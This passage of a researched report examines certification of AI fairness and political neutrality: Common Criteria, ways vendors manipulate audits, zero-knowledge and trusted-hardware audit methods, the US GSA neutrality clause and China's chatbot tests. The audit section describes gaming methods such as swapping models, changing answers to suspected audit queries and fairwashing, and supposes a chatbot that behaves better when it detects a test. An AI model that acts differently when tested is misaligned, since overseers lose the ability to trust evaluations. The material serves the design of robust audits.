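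In a 2024 regulation, the European Union created the EUCC, its own scheme based on Common Criteria. The scheme has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how thoroughly the laboratory looks for vulnerabilities. Europe has therefore kept different depths of evaluation, while the United States has chosen uniform requirements.

The two approaches coexist in 2026. CCDB's *CC and CEM addenda* (2021) set out official rules for exact conformance, the 2022 edition of the standard adopted them, and ISO (2026) published a fifth edition in May. QIMA's *Common Criteria in 2026* (2026) counts 31 countries in the recognition arrangement, including Cyprus, which joined in 2025. Patel considers it an open question whether the American and European methods will converge or the arrangement will split into regional systems.

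### Do higher levels mean fewer flaws?

Janovsky and colleagues built software that matched certified products with a US government database of known vulnerabilities. They collected 5,356 certificates, of which 1,631 were still active. They excluded smart cards, because that industry seldom reports flaws to the database, and found 362 certified products with at least one known vulnerability.

That is about 7% of all the certificates, and about half of the 684 that the software could match to a product in the database. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many certified products have flaws. The first counts products missing from the database as having no flaws. The second leaves those products out, but a product is more likely to be listed if somebody has reported a flaw in it. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, 89% of the software's matches were correct.

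About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. The laboratories couldn't have looked these up, so missing them doesn't show that they were careless. The other 41% were already public when the certifier issued the certificate. Some of the affected products may have included a patch, but the public documents don't show which ones.

The researchers then checked whether products with higher levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. They used a rank correlation, where −1 means that vulnerabilities consistently decrease in number or severity as the level rises, 1 means that they consistently increase, and 0 means there is no consistent relationship. The correlation was effectively zero (−0.02) for the number of vulnerabilities and −0.28 for their average severity. Squaring −0.28 gives about 0.08, so a product's level accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in the severity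 rankings.

Products that were checked more closely therefore had somewhat less severe flaws, but the checking may not be the cause, because vendors that pay for certification at a high level may already write more careful code. The study also had no comparable group of uncertified products, so it can't show whether certification makes products safer. The most common types of flaw were similar to those other researchers had found in open-source software.

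Some of the worst flaws were in products with high levels of assurance. ROCA, which became public in 2017, was a weakness in how chips made by Infineon generated encryption keys, and it could let an attacker work out a private key. Evaluators had rated these chips as resistant to highly capable attackers. Estonia used affected chips in its national identity cards and learned of the problem only shortly before an election in which citizens could use the cards to vote online.

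An earlier official memo had named two other products that used the same faulty code library as the Estonian cards but a different certified chip. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to those products. Public certification documents made this search possible, although somebody still had to know that the chips shared the library.

Another flaw, Minerva, shows how a product can be insecure even when it uses a certified component. A certified smart card relied on a certified code library that offered two sets of functions, one secure and one fast. The library's security target stated that the fast functions lacked protection against certain attacks. The card's developers probably used them by mistake.

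### Who pays, and what happens after a patch

The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, and Janovsky and colleagues argue that this gives laboratories an incentive to pass products that should fail. The incentive matters more in the search for vulnerabilities than in most functional tests, which follow published instructions that leave little room for leniency. The search depends much more on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. Under US profiles, the evaluator looks up known flaws and then tries to break in as an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge would.

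Patel cites a certified device for entering card PINs that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside. Nobody at the laboratory seems to have considered such a cheap attack.

The national certifier provides some protection against a lenient laboratory. In one Canadian case, the vendor recorded that it had expanded the boundary of its evaluation to address the certifier's comments. Patel, whose experience as an evaluator covers one US laboratory from 2019 to 2021, describes in detail how such problems arise but does not try to measure how common they are.

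Evaluations usually take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The result applies to a fixed version of the product. When the vendor releases a security patch, customers who install it may no longer be running the certified version, while those who don't will be running software with a known flaw.

Vendors can get approval for minor changes without a full new evaluation, but the process is often slow or hard to check. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 such updates to products with vulnerabilities found since certification. One update, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that were public before the certifier approved the product. In several others, vulnerabilities were dismissed as outside the evaluation's scope, and the reasons were given only in a confidential report.

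### What could carry over to fairness and neutrality

For a contested property, the most useful feature of Common Criteria is that each verdict refers to a published claim. If Northpointe had needed a security target for COMPAS, ProPublica could have objected to the metric Northpointe chose, much as Shapiro objected to the profile for Windows. The two would still have disagreed, but a court could have seen that they were arguing about which requirement to choose, not about what COMPAS did.

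Public profiles would make it harder for vendors to choose whichever metric makes their models look best. One profile might define political neutrality as even-handedness and another as declining to take sides. A chatbot could pass the first and fail the second, and a buyer would know which one to ask for. Exact conformance would stop the vendor from leaving out requirements its model fails. New York's experience suggests that a profile should also specify the data and the scope of the test. The tests would also have to be public so that outsiders could criticize them.

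Profiles would not remove the mathematical conflict between definitions of fairness. Common Criteria lets a product conform to several profiles at once, and a security vendor can often do this by adding features. But no added feature would have let COMPAS fully satisfy both Northpointe's measure and ProPublica's.

Separating the roles of vendor, laboratory and certifier would also help. In New York, a certifier who checked only the arithmetic would have caught the impact ratios above 1.

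Separating the roles would not be enough if vendors still chose and paid the auditors. Neutrality auditors choose the questions and decide what counts as equal treatment, so they have at least as much discretion as security evaluators looking for vulnerabilities. A certifier could reduce the pressure to favor vendors by assigning the auditors and collecting the fees itself.

### Where the comparison breaks down

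Patches already make firewall certificates go out of date, and chatbots change more often and less predictably. If an evaluation took six months and the vendor released a new model every two months, the certified model would be three releases old when the certificate arrived. Scores can also change sharply between versions, as Grok's did for even-handedness.

Patel discusses two ways to certify software that changes constantly. A certifier could approve the process that produces each version and test a sample of versions, or certify a stable core and allow the rest to change. The Windows 2000 evaluation partly used the first approach, because it also covered Microsoft's procedure for handling security flaws. But a good process is weaker evidence about a chatbot, since a vendor can follow the same training procedure and get a model that behaves differently. The second approach seems even less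 suitable, because an update to a model's weights can affect all its answers.

Security tests also tend to give definite answers. If a vendor claims that its product supports twelve encryption methods, the laboratory can try each one and may find that only nine work. But a chatbot can treat one pair of political requests unequally and still pass, because the requirement concerns how often this happens. A neutrality profile would so have to specify the number of pairs, the grader and the margin of error. Patel considers it unclear what a security requirement for a machine-learning classifier should assert.

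This obstacle is probably the easiest to overcome, because Common Criteria already includes some statistical work. Laboratories have to estimate how unpredictable a device's source of random numbers is. This can be difficult in practice because the analysis may need more data than the device can store, but nobody disputes what the estimate is for.

The lack of an agreed list of threats is a more serious problem. The NSA's profile for Windows 2000 didn't list any threats either, but the agency could derive its requirements from three widely accepted policies: only authorized people should get into the system, they should have access only to the information they need, and they should be accountable for what they do. Shapiro thought the resulting requirements were too weak, but he did not want any of them reversed.

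People want opposite things from a neutral chatbot. One profile might require it to write the best possible essay against vaccines, while another might require it to correct the user. Stricter requirements would not resolve this disagreement, though they might resolve a dispute over a weak security profile.

The people who choose the requirements may also not be the ones harmed by a bad choice. The standard treats the customer as the "risk owner", whose needs the evaluation should serve. That works for a company protecting its own files, but less well for identity cards, whose holders didn't choose the chip. With COMPAS, the customer was a court and the people at risk were defendants. In New York, the customers were employers and the people at risk were job applicants. If only customers and vendors wrote the fairness profiles, a certificate could be accurate and still omit the requirements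 that mattered most to the people the system judged.

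## What can cryptography prove about an audit?

A Common Criteria laboratory physically has the product it tests, but an AI auditor can often only query a model on the vendor's computers over the internet, and has to trust that customers get the same model. A dishonest vendor could show the auditor one model and deploy another, or use a single model but change its answers to any question that looks like part of an audit.

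Volkswagen's diesel engines ran software that recognized a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution only during the test, a fraud that became public in 2015. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) cites the case in defining a "manipulation-proof" audit, whose estimate must stay accurate even if the company later switches to another model that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions.

A more recent case involves Meta's public ad library. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the ads it found.

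A company can also mislead auditors who ask for explanations. If its model is unfair, it can find a simple set of rules that makes nearly the same decisions but scores better on a fairness metric, then present those rules as the model's reasoning. Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) called this *fairwashing*. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such rules can also account for later decisions they weren't built to explain, so checking them against new cases may not expose the deception.

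### What queries alone can reveal

A vendor may need to change very few answers. Suppose an auditor submits the records of 200 men and 200 women, and the gap between their selection rates is 1 percentage point over the limit. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by half a point, so the vendor has to change only two. Godinot and colleagues give the general rule:

changed answers ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

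The auditor can include some questions whose real answers it already knows, perhaps from asking them earlier as an ordinary customer. If it includes five such questions, and each has an 80% chance of going unnoticed by the vendor, the auditor would catch those two changes only about 2% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit in a larger set of questions. The vendor answers 2,000 questions and locks in its answers, and the auditor retrieves 400 of them through encrypted requests that the vendor can't read. By their formula, a vendor could get a 95% chance of passing by changing 220 answers, which would raise its risk of getting caught to about 37%. But a vendor willing to gamble could change only ten answers, which would bring the full set down to the limit and give the vendor a roughly even chance of passing. Its risk of getting caught would still be about 2%. Godinot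 and colleagues calculated that their method often roughly doubled the chance of detection for three real datasets.

None of this stops the vendor from switching models afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness a vendor could then add. Take 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with half of each group selected, and an auditor who checks 200 people. The vendor can deploy a model that repeats those 200 answers, selects all the remaining men and rejects all the remaining women. If B is the number of people checked, N the number of decisions the vendor would like to reverse and s the size of the larger group, the gap can grow by at least

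(N − B) / s = (1,000 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.8

or 80 percentage points. The auditor would have to check 1,000 well-chosen people to rule this out. This is a worst case, which assumes a model flexible enough to memorize any set of answers, and the ordinary models in the paper's experiments allowed less manipulation. Still, *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that a company with a large enough model can always game a query-only audit without losing much accuracy.

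Private knowledge gives the auditor some protection. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) establishes conditions under which an auditor who knows the correct answers can prevent manipulation. A public dataset doesn't help, because the vendor can consult it too.

A chatbot vendor may have swapped in a cheaper model simply to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family and a compressed copy of the advertised one. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for substitution in the returned text alone, using the probabilities the advertised model would have given each word. The auditor needs its own copy of that model, so this method can't be used for most commercial models. Detection is hardest when the vendor swaps only a small share of requests. Honest vendors use different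 settings and hidden instructions, which can be mistaken for substitution.

### Committing to a model and proving a metric

Cryptography lets an auditor check a model without seeing it. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the vendor can't later find different weights that match it. The vendor then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that a statement about the hidden weights is true without revealing anything else about them.

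*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) applies this to individual decisions. A bank commits to its model before launch. Each loan applicant then gets a decision and a distance. Anyone, whatever their sex, would get the same decision if their other details, such as income, are within that distance of the applicant's. A proof shows that the bank computed the decision and the distance from the committed weights, and the applicant can check the proof in seconds.

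Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, prove a group metric instead, such as the gap in selection rates. Their system has three stages:

1. The vendor commits to its model and a test dataset, and proves that the gap on that dataset is below a public limit.
2. Customers use the model as usual. For each answer, the customer sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of the exchange, which reveals nothing about its content.
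3. The vendor proves that the gap across all those exchanges is also below the limit. The auditor picks a random sample from each group, and the vendor proves that those answers came from the committed model and match the fingerprints.

The third stage catches a vendor that switches models. If cheating changes the measured gap by ε and the auditor checks ν answers from each group, the vendor goes undetected with probability at most (1 − ε/2)^ν. For a change of 1 percentage point and 3,800 answers per group, this limit is about five in a billion. Auditing a simple model took around 83 minutes on a laptop.

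Franzese and colleagues assume that the vendor, the auditor and the customers don't collude, and that nobody invents customers. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that existing defenses of this kind rely on an honest auditor, and studies what happens when the auditor works for the vendor. Vendors often choose and pay their auditors, so assuming the auditor is honest leaves a real gap.

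A valid proof can also be nearly worthless if the vendor knew the test data in advance. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, built a model that was over 99% accurate on the audit data but less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. Other models looked almost perfectly fair in the audit but were almost as unfair as possible outside it. Of nine published schemes, six were at least partly vulnerable, though FairProof and OATH were not among them.

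The remedy is for the vendor to commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh data, and to produce the proof only after that. With 10,000 fresh examples, a model whose true error rate was more than 4 percentage points over the limit would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing an accuracy audit.

### Proofs for language models

Fairness proofs have so far covered relatively small models that classify or score people. *FairZK* (2025) scaled these proofs to a model with 47 million weights by calculating fairness from the weights and summary information about the inputs, instead of running the model on a dataset. Chatbots are hundreds or thousands of times larger.

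Recent systems prove something simpler, that a particular model produced a particular text. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) did this for a model with 32 billion parameters. The proof for 4,096 tokens, the word fragments that models process, took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU), 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Sable doesn't fully hide the model's weights, and a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a model of about 400 billion parameters and hides its weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, fixes the weights when the vendor publishes its commitment and aims to keep them hidden no matter how many proofs follow.

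An auditor could combine such proofs with an ordinary test. Anthropic's even-handedness test, for example, has 1,350 pairs of requests, which produce 2,700 replies. At Sable's rates of 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents per reply, proving where every reply came from would take about 69 hours on one GPU and cost about $173, assuming each request and reply fit into 4,096 tokens. If a model graded the replies, somebody would have to prove or rerun the grading too.

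However, the proof applies to a modified model. Computers round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so Solberg replaces the original with a version that uses only whole numbers. The two agree on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. Whole-number versions of two related models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but that does not guarantee similar answers about politics. The certificate would cover the model customers use only if the vendor served them the whole-number version.

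### Tests inside protected hardware

The second approach relies on special hardware instead of mathematical proof. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer whose memory stays encrypted, so even the machine's operator can't read or alter it. The chip can also sign a record of the software running inside, using a key that never leaves the chip.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test a model that the auditor can't see with questions that the vendor can't see. Both parties check the chip's signed record, then send in the encrypted model and test. The software runs the test, and the chip signs a statement that ties the result to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the data. The statement goes into a public log. Customers can later use the model inside the same kind of hardware, where each answer comes with a signature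 showing that the tested model produced it.

Their prototype ran a compressed model with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's servers. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as running the uncompressed model on an unprotected GPU. Much of the difference arose because the protected hardware had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a version with one might cost as little as five times the normal price. They also noted that protection didn't extend across several GPUs, which the largest models need. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's newer hardware can protect a model running across several GPUs.

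The design also lets a vendor test a compressed copy and deploy the original, with a signature showing that the copy was made from the original. Schnabl and colleagues treat the copy's result as a valid approximation of the original's. That approximation isn't good enough for a certificate, because compression can change a model's answers.

Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's maker. Physical tampering is also a risk, because the vendor under audit may operate the machine. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, reports that Nvidia excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from what its H100 chip is meant to withstand.

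| System | What it can show | Largest model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | A decision doesn't depend on traits such as sex, for similar applicants | Two hidden layers, of 8 and 2 units | About 70 seconds per decision on German loan data |
| OATH | The gap between groups of real customers is below a limit | 42.5 million parameters | Under 10 seconds per customer query (estimate) |
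| FairZK | A fairness score computed from the weights | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| Sable | A known model wrote a text | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | A hidden model wrote a text | About 400 billion parameters | About 1 second per 111 tokens |
| Attestable Audits | A test gave a certain result on a model | 8 billion parameters, compressed | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens |

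### What a valid proof leaves open

At best, cryptographic methods prove that test T gave result R on model M. That would settle many disputes about how the audit was carried out, such as whether the vendor swapped the model or miscalculated the score.

A cryptographic check that the deployed software matches the audited version would not have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because its cars ran the same software on the road as in the laboratory. A chatbot that behaves better when it detects signs of a test would also pass, since its weights are the same in both settings. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road. The closest equivalent here is OATH's third stage, which audits answers to real customers.

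A proof about one model also doesn't cover the others the vendor tried and discarded. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) finds that a vendor can hide this selection from most audits, even those in which the auditor retrains the model from the vendor's code and data. It proposes that vendors register their plans in advance and let auditors check the code and data against them. A proof doesn't check the records that go into it either. If ProPublica had attached a proof to its COMPAS figures, the proof would have been valid despite the error Barenstein later found in the data.

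Above all, a proof can't show that T measures fairness, which is a question of construct validity. FairProof and OATH define fairness differently. A lender that ignores race but relies heavily on postcodes could give most applicants good certificates under FairProof's definition, yet fail OATH's test because it approves one race far more often than another, and both proofs would be correct. A lender that rejected every applicant would pass both tests.

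The same is true of neutrality. In the earlier example of 500 matched pairs of political requests, a proof could establish how the chatbot treated each pair. The vendor would still pass the chatbot because it looks only at the net lean, while the auditor, who counts every unequal pair, would still fail it.

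## What happened when the US government made neutrality a contract term?

A large customer can write a definition of neutrality into its contracts. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Over the next 15 months, officials turned the principles into a guidance memo and then into three versions of a contract clause. The final version, which took effect on October 19, 2026, omits most of the order's language about neutrality.

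### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

The memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out both principles. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues spending and purchasing rules to agencies. The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

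The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them.

An auditor would need different evidence for each part. The first is mainly about a model's answers, which anyone with access can test. The second is about what the developer intended, which may show up only in the company's internal records. In most tests, chatbots lean left, but an unintended lean from the training data would not violate the second part. It might not violate the first either, if "manipulate" implies intent.

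The exception for judgments that users can readily find could arguably let a developer give its model a political slant if it tells users about the slant. Common Criteria similarly lets a vendor claim modest security as long as it publishes the claim.

The two principles can also conflict, and neither takes priority. If a model adds corrections to an essay against vaccines but not to one in favor of them, one agency could see this as truth-seeking and another as taking sides.

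### What OMB told agencies to ask for

OMB issued the memo, M-26-04, on December 11, 2025. It covers every language model that a federal agency buys, including through a reseller or as part of another product. National security systems are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where feasible. Agencies don't have to apply the requirements to models they acquire under a free, open-source license, but they should check them before use.

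Agencies had to include the principles in new contracts immediately. Where practicable, they were to amend existing contracts before extending them. They also had until March 11, 2026, to give employees a way to report answers that violated the principles.

At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer trained and tested the product
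- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be a general inbox.

None of these requires the vendor to test its model for political bias. A vendor that already publishes the usual documents for its customers would have little to add.

An agency may ask for more if it needs further assurance, for example because the public will use the model. It can request the system prompt and details of the kinds of output the vendor's filters block, any training done abroad, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. It can also request the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

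Anthropic's even-handedness test uses such pairs, while OpenAI's test grades one reply at a time. Either company could submit its own test, since OMB prescribes no metric, minimum score or outside auditor. An agency comparing the two vendors might receive an even-handedness score of 94% from one and a bias score close to zero from the other, and it would have no way to tell which model is more neutral. In practice, the vendor defines neutrality under the memo, and the agency decides whether to accept the definition.

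The optional documents would still be useful. For example, an agency that asked for system prompts could notice that a vendor had tested its model with special instructions on political balance. Vought also recognizes that the principles matter more for some uses than others. For a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, truth-seeking will probably be more relevant than neutrality.

The OMB memo is much firmer on penalties than on the definition of neutrality. It tells agencies to make the documentation requirements "material to eligibility and payment", which makes it easier for them to terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise.

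### Three versions of one clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, wrote the principles into a standard clause numbered 552.239-7001. Most of the clause concerns the protection of government data. GSA released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. It requested comments on a second draft in June, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), an alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, compares the two drafts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the main changes in the final text.

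| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | Make "commercial efforts to ensure" that the model follows the principles | "Ensure" that it does | Use "reasonable efforts" to make it answer factual questions accurately and objectively |
| Forbidden slant | "Ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | "Ideological dogma" in general | No list of principles, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
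| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | "At any time" |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contractor pays up to a cap set by the contracting officer | Contractor pays up to 25% of the value of the affected order |

GSA copied the principles into the March draft almost word for word, but left out the exception for judgments that the user prompts or can readily find. A contractor could therefore no longer defend a slant by having disclosed it. Read literally, the draft might even have forbidden contractors from training a model to write partisan speeches on request.

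The March draft also barred models from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Some people define neutrality as declining to take sides, and a vendor that trained its model to decline could have violated this rule. GSA removed the rule in June.

Contractors also had to check their models regularly against "verified factual sources". This was a rough test of truth-seeking, but GSA did not specify who would verify the sources.

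In June, GSA relaxed much of the clause but made the neutrality requirement stricter by deleting the words "commercial efforts". Pullin and colleagues point out that a contractor could no longer excuse a violation by citing the commercial practices of the company that supplied the model. Many contractors sell access to models they didn't build and can't retrain. The developers couldn't honestly have promised perfect compliance either, since even the answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not get a perfect score on its own test.

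The June draft also listed ways a slant might enter a model, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and the documents a model retrieves. Pullin and colleagues think this made the prohibition harder to evade. An auditor could have used the list to decide where to look for ideological dogma, but not to recognize it.

The new terms gave contractors some protection. GSA had to give them written notice and a chance to fix the problem before it could terminate a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

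### What survived in the final text

GSA's final text requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to answer factual questions, prioritizing accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Because this requirement largely covers the contractor's work rather than the model's behavior, a contractor could comply and still deliver a model with a political lean.

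Under the same sentence, the contractor "must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. GSA presumably means the model must. The second "must" makes it unclear whether reasonable efforts are enough for this part, or whether a single overconfident answer would violate the clause.

The phrase "unbiased AI principles" hasn't disappeared completely. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that GSA deleted the list of principles but can still ask contractors for related documents and testing methods. A contractor would have to look up the principles in the order or in OMB's memo.

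Contractors must also notify the government within seven days of a material change that materially increases bias in the model's answers. GSA's March draft had a similar rule but didn't specify how to measure bias. Without a measure, the contractor is the first to decide whether an update has made its model more biased.

The government's rights are broader. It can test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. Both earlier drafts let the government suspend a model only until the contractor had dealt with the problem. The final text has no such limit, so it is stricter on this point.

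The contractor therefore has some say in what counts as a reasonable effort, while the government decides what counts as ideological and can stop using the model if it dislikes the result. A suspension for ideological content would also be a public judgment on the vendor if other buyers heard about it.

The clause now applies only when the government buys AI, not when a contractor uses a chatbot internally. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that the clause covers AI features in document and productivity software if they are a material part of the product and handle government data. The June draft had excluded models built into common products such as word processors.

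### Tests that contractors can't see

The March draft let GSA test models at any time using "its own benchmarks". The contractor had to provide the tools for running them, but the government did not have to reveal its questions, methods or results. The June draft required disclosure only if the government cited bias as its reason for acting against a contractor, by which point the contractor might already be facing the loss of its contract.

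In describing the final text, Will mentions the right to test but no duty to disclose the benchmarks. If GSA dropped the June requirement to disclose them, an agency could suspend a model for ideological content without showing the contractor which answers it objected to.

Keeping test questions secret makes sense because a vendor that knows them can train its model to answer them well. GSA's March draft reinforced the secrecy by classifying its benchmarks as government data. Contractors could not train models on that data, and their staff could look at it only when strictly necessary. But the contractor would still run the model during testing, so this protection depended on the contractor obeying the rules.

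GSA also planned to test the product as government employees use it, rather than a copy supplied for an audit. Repeated tests of the live product can reveal when a vendor has switched models or released a worse update.

However, GSA kept its definition of neutrality secret as well as its questions. Even a contractor that had run the same questions could not tell whether its model complied without knowing whether the government looked at the model's net lean or counted every unequal reply.

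ACT (2026), a technology trade group, proposed a sensible compromise in its comments on the June draft. It asked GSA to give contractors a "high-level and immutable description" of the benchmarks when they sign the contract, and a defined period to fix any faults. The benchmark questions could stay secret. Because the description could not change, an agency could not adopt a new definition after seeing an answer it disliked.

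Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a contractor will get an adverse result without having done anything wrong. The March draft gave the right to test to "the Government", which it defined as any entity that can buy through GSA. Suppose 20 agencies each test a model that meets the standard, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one agency fails the model is about 64%. The chance would be lower if the agencies used similar questions.

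### A job advertisement

Whether a chatbot's response counts as neutral can depend on the contract's wording. In a hypothetical case, a federal employee asks a chatbot to write a job advertisement, and it adds an unrequested sentence encouraging women and ethnic minorities to apply. The vendor trained the model to use inclusive language and says so in its public guidelines.

Under the order's principles, the vendor could argue that any ideological judgment in the sentence is readily accessible to users because the guidelines are public. The March draft would have removed that defense, and an official could have pointed to the explicit reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. Under the June draft, the official would first have had to argue that inclusive hiring is an ideological dogma.

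The final text's main duty hardly applies, because the employee wasn't asking a factual question. But the employee didn't ask for the sentence, so the government could count it as unsolicited ideological content and suspend the model.

The word "unsolicited" also affects which existing tests are relevant. Anthropic's test consists mostly of requests to take a side, so the government can learn little from it about opinions that a model volunteers. GPT-5.5, for instance, did well on that test but usually argued only for the left in The Washington Post's test. An agency could suspend the model over a result like the second even if the vendor had submitted the first as evidence of neutrality.

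The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that the March draft also had no standard for distinguishing ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. Some companies test their models for bias against demographic groups, as state laws increasingly require, and the firm warned that the government might treat those testing programs as prohibited ideological content. Evidence that a company used to show a state regulator its model was fair could then count against it in a federal contract.

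### Objections and the case for the rule

The clause drew opposition from technology companies and from groups that often criticize them. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to the June draft. The disputed terms included the unbiased AI principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. These companies sell to the government or supply those who do, so they have an interest in lighter obligations.

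Four civil-society organizations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn, sent GSA a joint letter that named the principles as one of their main concerns. Their representatives worry less about the cost to vendors than about what officials could do with vague language. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Will that people could understand "ideological content" very differently. She fears the government could apply the term to any content it dislikes.

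Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at CDT, has a similar concern about the words that replaced the principles. He said that an administration with a political agenda could interpret "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" broadly, and that an official might use them to "force the hand of a vendor". He still considers the final text a significant improvement because it contains less that could be misused.

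Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of the neutrality language with "Hallelujah". In her view, the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is "both technically and contractually". She also noted that the executive order still binds GSA, which limited how much it could change.

Some kind of rule is easier to justify than GSA's wording. Vought says the order aims for reliable answers free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". A government that uses chatbots to draft documents and answer the public has good reason to care whether they favor one party, and most tests that measure the direction of political bias find a lean. McSherry said it was hard to criticize the government for wanting to check models for bias, but she objected to requirements that contractors and the public can't understand.

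That objection is persuasive. New York's audit law prescribed a metric but no passing score. GSA's clause prescribes neither, yet it lets an agency suspend a model. The clause also doesn't provide for an independent certifier. The vendor supplies documents about its own product, and the government tests a product it uses, so neither would be issuing a certification as ISO/IEC defines it.

An outside certifier could have given contractors a published test to meet, but GSA would first have had to choose a definition. Instead, GSA removed most of the language that needed defining. This makes the clause easier for contractors to accept, but each agency has to interpret "ideological content" for itself when it runs a test.

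GSA may revise the wording again. It issued the final text as a "class deviation", which changes its purchasing policy before formal rulemaking, and says it will take public comments during the rulemaking. In the meantime, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add the clause on November 6 to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts from which agencies can order.

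## When does certification become political control?

GSA's clause applies only to companies that sell to the government. A state body that can judge products offered to the public has more power over political speech. China already tests chatbots for political content. In the United States, a senator proposed in 2019 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, certify large social media platforms as politically neutral. In 2026 the FTC proposed treating some hidden slants in AI models as deception.

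### China's question banks

Chinese companies assess a generative AI service for safety and submit a report when they register it with regulators. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national standards committee TC260, sets out the tests. Vendors such as Baidu and Alibaba helped draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

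The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the image of the state, or promoting terrorism. Another nine concern discrimination, for instance by gender, age or health, and would look familiar to a Western auditor. The remaining 14 include copyright infringement and defamation.

Each company writes its own test questions. The standard recommends at least 2,000, with 50 or more for each of the 17 risks in the first two categories and 20 or more for each of the others. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870. The company then checks the model's answers by hand, by keyword, and with a classification model. Each check uses at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

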